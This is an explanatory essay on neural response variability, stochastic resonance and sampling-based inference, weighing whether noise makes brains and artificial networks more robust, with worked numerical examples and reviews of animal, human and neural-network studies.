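# Whether noise and random sampling make biological inference robust, and what that implies for AI

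## Neural variability, robustness and calibration: the question stated

Trial-to-trial variability is the difference among a neuron's responses to repeated presentations of the same stimulus. It occurs throughout the nervous system, and for a long time most researchers treated it as noise and averaged it away. Some theorists now argue that it is useful, either because it helps neurons detect weak signals or because it expresses how uncertain the brain is about what it sees. Machine-learning engineers deliberately add random numbers to artificial neural networks, often in the hope of reducing mistakes on degraded or maliciously altered inputs. The inference that noise helps brains see well, because brains are noisy and see well, combines several separate claims, and most of its terms need to be defined first.

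### One image, many responses

In *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (2021), Festa, Aschner and colleagues recorded from a macaque's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, while the animal held its gaze still. They showed one patch of a natural photograph at several sizes and computed each neuron's statistics over 110 presentations. The number of spikes (the brief electrical pulses neurons use to communicate) varied between repeats of an identical image.

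The usual measure of this variability is the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count across trials divided by its mean. Suppose a neuron fires 6, 2, 9, 5, 9 and 5 spikes in six presentations of a stimulus. The mean is 6. The deviations from the mean are 0, −4, 3, −1, 3 and −1, and their squares add up to 36. Dividing by five, one fewer than the number of trials, gives a variance of 7.2, so the Fano factor is 7.2/6 = 1.2.

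A neuron that gave exactly six spikes every time would score 0. A Poisson process, in which spikes occur at random at a constant average rate, scores 1. Visual neurons tend to score a little above 1. Festa and colleagues found an average of 1.22 for small images and 1.15 for large ones in 261 neurons from anaesthetised macaques. Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, got about 1.21 from mice watching repeats of a 30-second film. These are averages over very different cells. Sooriyaarachchi, Zhan and Baker (2025), in *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex*, played the same film of natural images 20 times to anaesthetised cats and found that even neurons recorded simultaneously differed greatly in how reliably they responded.

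A Fano factor above 1 can be read as a sign that something the experimenter did not control changed between trials. Suppose a neuron spikes at random around an expected count of 8 on the half of trials when the animal is alert, and around 4 on the half when it is drowsy. The mean count is 6. Random spiking contributes a variance equal to the mean, 6, and the change in expected count adds 2² = 4, because the expected count is always 2 away from the mean. The total variance is 10, so the Fano factor is about 1.67.

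Neural variability has several candidate sources, at different scales. Ion channels, the proteins that let current through a cell's membrane, open and close at random (McDonnell, Goldwyn and Lindner, 2016, *Neuronal Stochastic Variability*). *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing* puts the resulting voltage fluctuations in the microvolt range, whereas most models that compute with noise need millivolts. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, contribute far more. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, put the chance that an arriving spike releases any neurotransmitter between 0.2 and 0.8. Networks of many nonlinear units that excite and inhibit one another also generate irregular activity, even if every unit is noiseless. The state of the whole brain drifts too. Akella and colleagues found the highest trial-to-trial variability in mouse cortex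 when slow rhythms dominated, a state in which the animals tended to be at rest.

Much of this variability therefore arises outside the neuron that displays it. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues note that a cortical neuron can fire very reliably when an experimenter injects the same current repeatedly. In *Noise in the nervous system*, Faisal, Selen and Wolpert define noise as random disturbances of signals, a narrower concept than variability. A neuron that fires more because the animal has woken up is variable but not noisy in that sense, and we cannot tell from a spike count whether a change in firing is noise.

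### Inference from ambiguous evidence

Most proposals that give neural variability a function concern inference. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) warn in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* that this word has two uses. Engineers say that a trained network "performs inference" whenever it maps an image to an answer. The older use goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, who thought perceiving meant working out which causes in the world could have produced the sensory evidence. Theories that treat neural variability as useful for perception under uncertainty use the word in Helmholtz's sense.

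Probability theory provides the standard for doing this well. Shin (2026), in *The neural code of perceptual inference*, sets it out with Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis about the world and E is the evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. P(E) is the total probability of the evidence under all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

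Suppose a mouse sees a dim shape in a corner that is either a cat or a shadow. Cats are rare there, so the prior is 0.1 for a cat and 0.9 for a shadow. A cat would produce a shape like this with probability 0.6, and a shadow with probability 0.2. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.06 for the cat and 0.18 for the shadow, which sum to 0.24, so the posterior for the cat is 0.06/0.24 = 0.25. The evidence favours the cat three to one, but the shadow is still more likely because the prior favours it nine to one. A mouse that kept only the more likely answer would lose important information, that there is a one in four chance of a cat. This is why theorists want the brain to represent the whole posterior rather than a single best guess.

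### Robustness and calibration

Arguing from brains to machines is difficult partly because "robustness" means different things in the two literatures. Shin uses it to mean redundancy, in which many neurons carry overlapping information, so the code survives the loss of some of them. In machine learning, the term usually concerns the input and covers two quite different demands.

A system is robust to random corruption if it still gives right answers when fog, blur or sensor noise degrades the image. Such corruption does not depend on how the system works. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers measure resistance to such attacks by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within a stated limit.

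A classifier can be robust to random noise and still be easy to fool deliberately. Suppose a simple one multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. An image scores 0.5, and then every pixel changes by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Each change moves the total by 0.0001. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, which is too little to change the answer. An attacker who knows the weights can choose every direction so that the total falls by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, to −0.5, which changes the answer. The deliberate changes are the same size at every pixel as the random ones, but they move the total a hundred times as far. Deep networks are not simple sums, but they behave approximately like sums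 when the changes are small enough.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Of all the answers a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Expected calibration error is the common single-number summary of the mismatch. A system can have either calibration or robustness without the other. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clear photographs and 60% of foggy ones, and reports 90% confidence on the clear ones and 60% on the foggy ones. It is perfectly calibrated in both conditions, but its accuracy falls sharply in fog. Another classifier stays right on 90% of photographs in fog but always reports 99.9% confidence. It is robust to fog but poorly calibrated, because it is wrong 10% of the time.

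A good score for calibration or robustness alone does not show that a program is useful. A program that answers "cat" with 50% confidence to every picture in an even mixture of cats and dogs is calibrated, and no attacker can change its answer, but it cannot tell cats from dogs.

### Four things noise might be

The most conservative view is that variability is a nuisance the brain tolerates. Shin observes that if the goal is a faithful record of the stimulus, the ideal response to a fixed input is a fixed response, and any scatter is harmful. Ageing offers some support. In *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task*, Zang, Khanal and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 18,000 neurons from 149 mice and found that older animals had higher Fano factors after a stimulus, a smaller drop in variability when the stimulus appeared, and slightly worse performance.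 This is only suggestive, because ageing changes the brain in many other ways. Rusakov and colleagues raise the possibility that synaptic noise is biologically unavoidable but hardly matters, because the brain already has so much irregular activity.

A different proposal is that noise helps neurons detect weak signals. A neuron fires only when its input crosses a threshold, so an input that is always slightly too small produces no spikes. Random fluctuations sometimes carry it over the threshold. This is an example of stochastic resonance, in which a nonzero level of noise improves the transmission of a signal through a nonlinear system.

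The more ambitious neural sampling hypothesis holds that neural activity at each moment is a random draw from the posterior. For the mouse in its corner, about a quarter of the draws would be "cat" and the rest "shadow". With a clear view of an empty corner, nearly all the draws would agree. On this account, the variability that experimenters used to average away encodes how sure the animal should be. Festa and colleagues built their model of V1 on this idea, and *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability* (Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli, 2025) extended it to pairs of neurons.

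Noise may also matter mainly while a system learns. In *Stochasticity in action potential backpropagation*, Antic, Milicevic and Lytton (2026) list preventing overfitting and promoting exploration among the proposed functions of randomness. Overfitting means memorising quirks of past examples that do not carry over to new ones. Noise must be present during perception to help detect a weak signal or sample a posterior, but its benefits for learning are stored in the connections and could in principle last after the noise stopped.

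These are compatible, because the same synapse could hinder a cell's signaling and help the process that adjusts the synapse's strength.

### The comparison with the best noise-free system

Showing that performance improves when noise rises from zero is not enough to distinguish noise that helps from noise that a system merely tolerates. Rusakov and colleagues simulated a hippocampal neuron with 50 excitatory synapses whose combined input was barely too weak to make it fire. With identical synaptic strengths, the cell produced very few spikes, but with about 5% random variation in strength it fired fairly reliably. When they removed the variation and doubled the cell's sodium conductance, which makes it more excitable, it fired even more reliably, so the noise had been making up for a badly placed threshold.

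The proper test is to compare the noisy system with the best noise-free one, made by removing the noise and re-tuning everything else. If the noise-free system still performs worse, the noise was contributing something that no other adjustment could supply. Otherwise, the noise was only compensating for poor tuning elsewhere.

*What Is Stochastic Resonance?* (McDonnell and Abbott, 2009) calls for experiments that remove an animal's naturally occurring variability and show that this removal alone impairs some function. Such a result would show that the brain as it stands depends on its noise, but not whether a brain that had developed without the noise would have done as well or better.

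The re-tuned rival must also be one that could exist, and this requirement gives defenders of useful noise their best reply. McDonnell and Abbott discuss populations of neurons that encode the same stimulus, in which the benefit of noise vanishes once every threshold is optimal. They argue that the optimal arrangement is too complex for real neurons to achieve, whereas a simple noisy arrangement performs nearly as well over a wide range of conditions. Rusakov and colleagues accept that zero noise is best for a neuron that can optimise its threshold, but add that learning keeps altering synapses and excitability, so no threshold stays optimal for long. The result can also depend on the measure used. Release probabilities of 0.2 to 0.8 score higher than perfect reliability when the measure is information per release of neurotransmitter, and so roughly per unit of energy.

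So a claim that noise helps is incomplete until it specifies what may be adjusted in the noise-free system used for comparison and how performance is defined. Both are hard to settle for a brain, but researchers can usually train a noise-free version of an artificial network, so they have much less excuse for omitting the comparison.

### From brains to artificial networks

McDonnell and Abbott suggest that if stochastic resonance turned out to explain part of the brain's superiority over computers at some tasks, the knowledge might transform the design of computers and sensors. Their argument, extended from stochastic resonance to any useful function of variability, has four premises.

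1. Biological perception is robust.
2. Its trial-to-trial variability is functional.
3. That function helps to produce the robustness.
4. The same mechanism carries over to artificial networks.

The conclusion that the right kind of noise should make artificial networks more robust depends on all four premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first needs behavioural evidence of how well animals and people recognise things when the input is corrupted or attacked. The second needs neural recordings and evidence on whether a noise-free nervous system could do the same job.

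Premise 3 makes a different claim from premise 2, though the two sound alike. Variability could serve to express uncertainty, and so improve calibration, without making anyone better at recognising a cat in fog. Premise 3 also has to specify a kind of robustness, since the toy classifier above withstood random changes but failed against deliberate ones of the same size. Premise 4 moves the mechanism from tissue, where noise is unavoidable, to software, where it is optional and where an attacker may have a complete copy of the network.

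## Stochastic resonance: when noise helps a threshold detect a weak signal

Stochastic resonance has the simplest mechanism of the proposals that give neural variability a function. The name dates from 1980, when the physicist Roberto Benzi used it for a theory of the ice ages. Small periodic changes in the Earth's orbit seemed too weak to start and end glaciations without help from random fluctuations in the climate. By 2009, McDonnell and Abbott had counted more than 2,300 publications that used the term, about a fifth of which also mentioned neurons.

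McDonnell and Abbott found that researchers were using the term "stochastic resonance" in two senses. In the narrow sense, the signal is periodic and weak compared with the noise, and the system flips between two stable states. In the broad sense, which they prefer, stochastic resonance is any benefit of noise to the processing of a signal. Much of the disagreement over whether brains use it comes from this difference. McDonnell and Abbott answer "yes, although it is difficult to prove" on the broad definition and "maybe" on the narrow one.

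### A detector with its threshold too high

A hypothetical detector fires whenever its input exceeds 1. Every input contains Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, and some inputs also contain a signal of size 0.5. Firing when the signal is present is a hit, and firing when it is absent is a false alarm. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one.

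With the signal present, the noise must exceed 0.5 to make the detector fire. With the signal absent, it must exceed 1. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, then

hits − false alarms = [1 − Φ(0.5/*s*)] − [1 − Φ(1/*s*)]

The detector's score rises and then falls as the noise increases, which is the characteristic pattern of stochastic resonance. At *s* = 0.1 the noise almost never reaches 0.5, so the detector almost never fires and scores about 0. At *s* = 0.7 it fires on 24% of the trials with a signal and 8% of those without, which gives a score of 0.16, about the best it can do. At *s* = 2 the noise is so large that the signal hardly matters. The detector fires on 40% of trials with the signal and 31% of those without, and the score falls to 0.09.

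Noise that helps the detector with weak signals can hurt it with strong ones. A signal of 1.5 crosses the threshold unaided, and the detector's score on it is almost perfect at *s* = 0.1. Noise at *s* = 0.7 raises the weak signal's score from 0 to 0.16 but lowers the strong signal's by about 0.31, to 0.69.

The best noise level also changes with the signal. It is about 0.46 for a signal of 0.9, 0.74 for a signal of 0.5, and 0.90 for a signal of 0.2. According to *Stochastic resonance without tuning* (Collins, Chow and Imhoff, 1995), any single unit, such as one sensory neuron or ion channel, needs its noise adjusted whenever the signal changes. An animal that relied on noise in this way would need some means of turning it up and down.

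### Moving the threshold instead

The detector can also be improved without any extra noise, by lowering its threshold to 0.25, halfway between no signal and the signal.

| Noise (*s*) | Score with threshold 1 | Score with threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With the lower, well-placed threshold, noise only reduces the score. The badly placed threshold scores at most 0.16, however much noise is added, while the well-placed one scores 0.99 at low noise.

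Tougaard (2000), in *Stochastic resonance and signal detection in an energy detector*, turned this into a general objection. His model detector measured the energy of its input to pick out a regular oscillation from background noise. Adding noise improved detection when the signal lay below the detector's criterion, but at best it worked as well as adjusting the criterion. He also thought the useful range of noise might be too narrow to matter to an animal. In his view, an experiment that finds stochastic resonance in a sense organ mainly reveals a mismatch between the organ's sensitivity and the signals the experimenter chose, without explaining its cause.

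Ward, Neiman and Moss (2002), in *Stochastic resonance in psychophysics and in animal behavior*, replied that the effect was more than a by-product of a misplaced criterion. Their models included neurons with a "soft" threshold, whose firing rises steeply but smoothly with the input. In some of these models, a standard measure of detectability peaked at a nonzero noise level. They conceded that the benefit of added noise has significant limits.

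In *Signal detection theory, detectability and stochastic resonance effects*, Tougaard (2002) then separated a model neuron into a part that adds up the input and a part that turns the total into spikes. Only the spike-generating part produced resonance. In the part that adds up the input, detectability fell steadily as noise rose. Likewise, in the worked example, the signal's height is 5 standard deviations of noise at *s* = 0.1 but only 0.71 at *s* = 0.7, so the input contains far more usable evidence in the quieter case. Noise recovers a little of the evidence that the high threshold discards.

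This settles the mathematics but not what a real neuron can do. The rest of the brain receives only a cell's spikes, not the input it has summed, so if the cell cannot adjust its threshold, evidence that never produces a spike is lost. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether neurons can adjust their thresholds, and how quickly.

Perception may also have no hard threshold. In *Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion*, a review of the sense of balance, Lacquaniti, La Scaleia and Zago (2023) point out that sensory scientists long ago abandoned the idea of a fixed level below which a stimulus has no effect. Instead, noise sets the limit on what an animal can detect, and without it even an arbitrarily small stimulus would cause a small response. If that is right for a whole sensory system, noise can improve detection much less there than in a single cell that either spikes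 or stays silent.

### Many units with the same threshold

The strongest reply to Tougaard is that noise can help a population of threshold units convey the size of a signal. Suppose 100 units all have a threshold of 0 and receive the same signal, and a later stage counts how many of them fire. Without noise, signals of 0.5 and 1.5 both make all 100 units fire, so the count shows only whether the signal was above or below zero. Now give each unit its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A signal of 0.5 makes about 69 units fire, give or take 5, and a signal of 1.5 makes about 93 fire, give or take 3, so the count now carries information about the signal's size. The noise must be independent, because noise common to all the units would leave them firing together or not at all.

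Audio engineers use a related trick called dithering. If a recorder rounds 0.3 to the nearest whole number, it gets 0 every time. If it first adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5, it gets 1 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.3.

The name for the effect in populations is suprathreshold stochastic resonance, because it does not require the signal to lie below the threshold. McDonnell, Stocks and Abbott (2007), in *Optimal Stimulus and Noise Distributions for Information Transmission via Suprathreshold Stochastic Resonance*, worked out how much the count can convey in a large array. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With *N* identical units, and with signal and noise as well matched as possible, the count carries about

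½ log₂ *N* − 0.40 bits

For 1,023 units that is about 4.6 bits. Without noise, the same units could convey at most 1 bit. But 1,023 noiseless units with thresholds suitably spread across the signal's range could convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so noise recovers less than half of that. Other researchers have found the same qualitative behaviour in arrays of more realistic model neurons.

McDonnell, Stocks and colleagues, in *Point singularities and suprathreshold stochastic resonance in optimal coding*, let the thresholds in an array differ and searched numerically for the best set at each noise level, using a Gaussian signal and Gaussian noise. With no noise, the best thresholds are all different. As the noise grows, they collect into fewer and fewer clusters. In very large arrays, once the standard deviation of the noise passes about 0.91 times that of the signal, it is best to give every unit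 the same threshold. McDonnell and colleagues concluded that stochastic resonance can be optimal in such arrays, unlike in a single detector.

Their conclusion is limited because the search held the noise fixed. A large array with identical thresholds conveys the most information when the noise is about 0.6 times the signal, and less as the noise grows beyond that. At that level, spreading the thresholds out would convey even more, if real neurons could manage it. Identical thresholds are the best choice only at higher noise levels, where reducing the noise would help. They are therefore a good design if the noise is large and unavoidable, but the calculation gives no reason for an animal to keep noise it could easily reduce.

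### Noise that the experimenter adds

Most experiments in living tissue test the single-threshold effect. In 1993 researchers applied a weak signal and artificial noise to crayfish mechanoreceptors, cells that respond to movement of the surrounding water, and observed stochastic resonance. The result prompted many similar experiments on other animals.

Onorato, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Noise Enhances Action Potential Generation in Mouse Sensory Neurons via Stochastic Resonance*, isolated the stage at which a sensory neuron fires. They grew sensory neurons from mice in a dish and injected steps of current, choosing for each cell the largest step that usually failed to make it fire. In six cells, the steps produced spikes in 27 of 200 trials on their own and in 147 of 185 trials with random fluctuations added. Noise alone produced none. The match between stimulus and response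 peaked at an intermediate noise level.

The experiment shows convincingly that noise can push a real neuron over its threshold. It also illustrates Tougaard's point, because the step was deliberately set just below threshold, and a slightly larger step would have made the cell fire without noise. The noise was also large, and at its usual setting it swung the total current between zero and twice the size of the step.

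*Use of behavioural stochastic resonance by paddlefish for feeding* (Russell, Wilkens and Moss, 1999) is the best-known demonstration in a whole animal. Paddlefish live in muddy North American rivers, where they use tens of thousands of electroreceptors on a long, flat snout to find plankton. Russell and colleagues put four young fish, one at a time, in a recirculating stream in the dark and released water fleas upstream. They passed a randomly varying electric current through the water during alternate eight-minute periods and filmed the fish with infrared cameras. Assistants who did not know the protocol then measured the prey's position at each of 4,891 strikes.

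With noise of about 0.5 microvolts per centimetre, the fish struck at prey over a wider area. The variance of the vertical distance between snout and prey rose about 1.6-fold on average, and the widening was statistically significant in three of the four fish tested individually. At 5 to 20 microvolts per centimetre, the fish struck only at nearby prey, and at 50 they almost stopped feeding.

Noise did not significantly change the number of water fleas the four fish caught per minute as a group at any level up to 2 microvolts per centimetre. Two fish caught about 50% more at the best level, and the other two caught no more than usual. The laboratory stream held fewer than two water fleas per litre, so it is hard to tell how much a wider reach would help in a river. The experiment also applies only to the single-threshold form of the effect, because every electroreceptor received the same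 noise and the array effect needs noise that differs from unit to unit.

Human vision shows a similar pattern. In *Stochastic resonance improves vision in the severely impaired*, Itzcovich, Riani and Sannita (2017) showed 14 people with severe visual impairment letters whose contrast was just too low for them to read. They added flickering random noise to every pixel at six strengths. Without noise, the participants recognised 0–30% of the letters. At each person's best noise level, they recognised 20–80%, and the improvement was individually significant for ten of the 14.

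Some of that gain comes from the method, which compared each person's highest score out of six with a single baseline. Each score rested on only 20 letters, so someone who truly recognised 20% at every noise level would score about 30% at the luckiest of the six. The average gain was close to 40 percentage points, too much for this kind of luck to explain. Itzcovich and colleagues examined the mechanism by estimating how many pixels would cross the viewer's threshold. Noise increased the number both inside the letter and in the background, but at moderate strengths it increased the number inside the letter more.

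The same result holds for touch. *A model for stochastic resonance-type behavior in sensory perception* (Gong, Matthews and Qian, 2002) uses a simple model from classical signal detection theory to reproduce both the improvements and the impairments that noise causes in tactile perception. These findings can therefore be explained without a special mechanism for exploiting noise.

All these studies add noise at the senses. In *Stochastic resonance enhances the rate of evidence accumulation during combined brain stimulation*, van der Groen, Tang and colleagues (2018) applied it to the brain instead. They passed a weak, randomly varying current through the scalp over the visual cortex while 15 volunteers judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. The experiment used four current strengths and five levels of difficulty, set by the share of dots that moved together.

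Performance improved only at a current of 0.25 milliamps, when 6% of the dots moved together, a level at which the volunteers were right only about 60% of the time. A gain at 0.375 milliamps was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Van der Groen and colleagues fitted a model in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary and then decides. The noise sped up the accumulation without moving the boundary, which suggests that it improved the evidence rather than making the volunteers readier to answer.

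In two further experiments they stimulated only the left or only the right visual cortex and found no benefit. They suggest that both hemispheres must receive noise at the same time, because each handles part of a stimulus at the centre of gaze. That is plausible, but they formed this hypothesis after seeing the result. Only one of the 20 combinations of current and difficulty was effective, and the group was small, so the evidence for a general claim about the brain is weak.

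### Noise that the animal makes itself

The argument from brains to machines requires that nervous systems benefit from their own variability, and none of these experiments shows that they do. McDonnell and Abbott make the same criticism of the early neural studies. If a cell responds better when an experimenter adds both signal and noise, that shows only that the cell has a threshold, which physiologists already knew.

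Paddlefish have a natural source of noise in the water fleas they eat. Russell and colleagues detected electrical fluctuations at least 5 centimetres from swarms of water fleas, and suggest that this background noise helps the fish find individual prey. If so, the fish would benefit from noise in the wild, but the noise would come from their prey rather than their own nervous system.

Crayfish provide more direct evidence. Pantazelou, Dames and colleagues (1995), in *Temperature Dependence and the Role of Internal Noise in Signal Transduction Efficiency*, changed the internal noise of the animals' mechanoreceptors by warming or cooling them. They kept some crayfish in warm or cold water for weeks beforehand to widen the usable temperature range. As the internal noise rose, the signal-to-noise ratio of the response rose exponentially, up to a maximum. At still higher temperatures the ratio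 fell, but so did the internal noise. The data therefore show better transmission at higher internal noise, but they don't show that too much noise does harm, as stochastic resonance also predicts. Temperature also changes much else in a cell, including how fast its ion channels open, so noise may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Two neurons near the crayfish's tail respond to light and also relay signals from the water-movement receptors. Pei, Wilkens and Moss (1996) found in *Light enhances hydrodynamic signaling in the multimodal caudal photoreceptor interneurons* that illuminating these neurons improved their response to weak, regular water movements. According to *Stochastic phase synchronization in the crayfish mechanoreceptor/photoreceptor system*, the usual interpretation is that light increases the noise in these cells, possibly through fluctuations in membrane voltage.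 Light could equally bring the cells closer to their threshold, which would help without any noise.

The most suggestive case is the inner ear, where hair cells detect movement through bundles of tiny projections. These jiggle constantly because of the thermal motion of the surrounding molecules. Lacquaniti and colleagues describe an experiment on isolated frog hair cells in which random displacements of 2 to 3 nanometres gave the greatest sensitivity to weak signals, and smaller or larger ones gave no benefit. The experimenters argued that thermal motion helps the cell's channels switch between open and closed. The cell cannot avoid this motion, but it has several ways of suppressing noise, such as coupling the projections so that they move together and their random movements average out.

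Deafness might supply the missing comparison, because the nerve fibres of deafened ears lack several sources of random activity that healthy ears have. Some researchers have therefore proposed adding controlled noise to the signals of cochlear implants, which restore hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve directly. If the noise improved hearing more than any re-tuning of the implant could, that would be good evidence that the healthy ear uses its noise. McDonnell and Abbott report the idea as a proposal that still needs testing.

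### Artificial networks

Artificial versions of stochastic resonance mostly support Tougaard's objection. Ludwig (2019) trained a small recurrent network, which processes its input in steps and carries information from each step to the next, to recognise handwritten digits. He also trained it to give an eleventh answer, "no digit", for blank images. When he dimmed the test images to a fifth or less of their normal contrast, the network usually answered "no digit". Adding random noise to the dimmed images restored part of its accuracy, which peaked at an intermediate noise level that depended on the contrast.

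Ludwig then removed the "no digit" answer. Noise no longer helped, and the network did better on dim images than the original had with noise. The "no digit" answer had acted as a threshold set too high for dim images. Ludwig defends the noisy version by arguing that a practical system needs this answer, since real cameras often have no digit in view. But he did not train the network on dim images, which is the obvious way to re-tune it. His noise was also never negative, so it brightened the images as well as randomising them, and brightening alone might account for some of the improvement.

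Noise can also help when a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, are simplified. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, trained small networks to tell pairs of similar images apart, such as a 7 and a 9. Replacing every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign reduced accuracy to chance, but accuracy partly recovered when they added moderate random noise to the weights before this step.

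Noise helps because rounding gives the smallest weights, which had mattered least, the same influence as the largest, and noise flips the signs of many of those small weights. But Jankowski and colleagues also improved the rounded network without randomness, by deliberately flipping the signs of the smallest weights or by deleting them. When they deleted the right number, the rounded network outperformed the full-precision network with the same number deleted.

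Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, describe an effect that looks like stochastic resonance but has a different cause. They trained recurrent networks, of the kind neuroscientists use to model brain circuits, with random noise added at every step. The tasks included computing a sine function, steering through a maze, and keeping track of position from speed and direction. The networks did worse when the noise was switched off after training, though engineers usually expect such networks to do as well or better. Their error was lowest at a noise level close to the one used in training, or somewhat below it in the more complex tasks.

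The cause is that the noise is added before each unit applies its threshold. In the simplest case, a unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the total is exactly 0 before the noise is added, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The unit then outputs a positive number half the time and zero the other half, so its average output is about 0.04, instead of the 0 it would always output without noise. A network trained with noise learns to compensate for the extra 0.04, so removing the noise introduces an error.

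Training pushes units towards this region because the flat part of the function blocks much of the noise. In the example, the variance of the output is only about a third that of the noise. When Eckstein and Srinivasan added the noise after the function instead, the flat part could no longer block it, and the networks worked best with no noise.

They regard this as overfitting to the noise. In a system that shows stochastic resonance, noise partly makes up for bad tuning, whereas these networks are well tuned to a noisy environment. On the sine task, networks trained with more noise performed worse even at the noise level that suited them best. Noise did help to train the maze network, which became unstable at lower noise levels, but that benefits learning, not signal detection.

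Eckstein and Srinivasan do allow one case in which resonance could be part of an efficient design. If spikes use energy and noise does not, noise can help push a cell over its threshold, and the system may use less energy overall. They cite a 2025 model of spiking networks by Koren and colleagues that behaves this way. The saving depends on the noise using no energy, which may not be true in a brain, where much of the variability comes from other neurons' spikes.

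Their networks also show how the removal experiment that McDonnell and Abbott wanted could mislead. A network trained on the sine task with substantial noise does worse when the noise is removed, even though a network trained with less noise does the task better.

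## Inference by sampling: how a noisy circuit could compute with probabilities

Stochastic resonance needs only noise of roughly the right strength. Under the stricter neural sampling hypothesis, a fluctuating population of neurons passes through the possible interpretations of the evidence, reaching each with a frequency roughly proportional to its probability. If so, the fluctuations are part of a general method of calculation that statisticians and engineers already use on problems they cannot solve exactly.

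### Replacing a sum with an average

The mouse looking into its corner had two hypotheses, so P(E), the total probability of the evidence, was a sum of two terms. A real scene has far more hypotheses. If a brain described an image by 100 features, each present or absent, it would have to sum over 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer that added a billion billion terms per second would need about 40,000 years. Features that vary continuously, such as brightness, turn the sum into an integral with one dimension per feature, which can be solved exactly in only a few cases.

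Sampling avoids the sum. Let *x* be a full description of the scene, and suppose we want the average of some quantity *f*(*x*) over the posterior. With *n* independent random draws from the posterior,

average of *f* ≈ [*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*

The typical error from *n* independent draws is √(V/*n*), where V is the variance of *f* under the posterior. The formula does not depend on the number of features, so for the same V, a scene with 100 features needs no more independent draws than a scene with one, although independent draws become harder to get. Once a circuit has the samples, it needs no extra computation to average over variables that don't matter. For example, to recognise a face whatever the lighting and viewpoint, it can count how often each person appears in the samples and ignore the rest of each sample.

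In *Interpreting Neural Response Variability as Monte Carlo Sampling of the Posterior*, Hoyer and Hyvärinen were the first to propose that cortical variability works like this. An influential earlier model had treated a cell's firing rate as the single most probable value of some image feature. A single value cannot show how uncertain the estimate is, or that there are two good candidates. Hoyer and Hyvärinen suggested that the rate instead moves among the plausible values. A circuit could collect samples over time from one cell per feature, which needs fewer cells, or all at once from a pool of identical cells that each carry one sample, which is faster.

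In one simulation, 80 model neurons sampled features of 50 patches of natural photographs, with 1,000 samples per patch. The variance of each neuron's response rose with its mean, as in real cortex, although the exact numbers did not match physiology. Researchers had usually taken this relationship as a sign of meaningless noise, but sampling can also produce it.

Hoyer and Hyvärinen also argued from perception. A Necker cube is a line drawing that people see as a box facing one way and then the other. The posterior over readings of the drawing has two peaks, and perception flips between them. If an experimenter alters the drawing to favour one reading, people see that reading for longer, as they would if perception sampled from the posterior. Hoyer and Hyvärinen took this as weak evidence that the brain draws its samples over time, since a pool of cells could have held both readings at once.

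### Langevin dynamics: drift plus noise

Sampling from a posterior does not require computing it first, because relative probabilities are enough. For the mouse, a shadow is three times as probable as a cat because 0.18 is three times 0.06, and P(E) cancels out of that ratio. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods use this fact to start from any state and repeatedly make a random change, under rules that ensure that, in the long run, the chain spends time in each state in proportion to its probability.

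Langevin dynamics is a rule of this sort for continuous variables. Take an unknown *x* whose prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and an observation of 1 whose measurement noise also has variance 1. This case has an exact solution, which makes it a good check. Precisions (one divided by the variance) add, so the posterior has precision 1 + 1 = 2 and variance 0.5. The prior and the observation are equally reliable, so the posterior mean lies halfway between them, at 0.5. The Langevin rule for this problem is

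new *x* = *x* + τ(1 − 2*x*) + √(2τ) × ε

where τ is a small step size and ε is a fresh random number from a standard bell curve. The term 1 − 2*x* is the slope of the logarithm of the posterior. It combines a pull towards the observation, 1 − *x*, with a pull towards the prior mean, −*x*.

With τ = 0.01 and *x* = 2, the drift moves *x* by −0.03 and the noise typically moves it by 0.14 in either direction. A single step is therefore mostly noise. But the noise has no preferred direction and the drift always points towards 0.5, so over many steps the values of *x* cluster around 0.5 with a variance of about 0.5.

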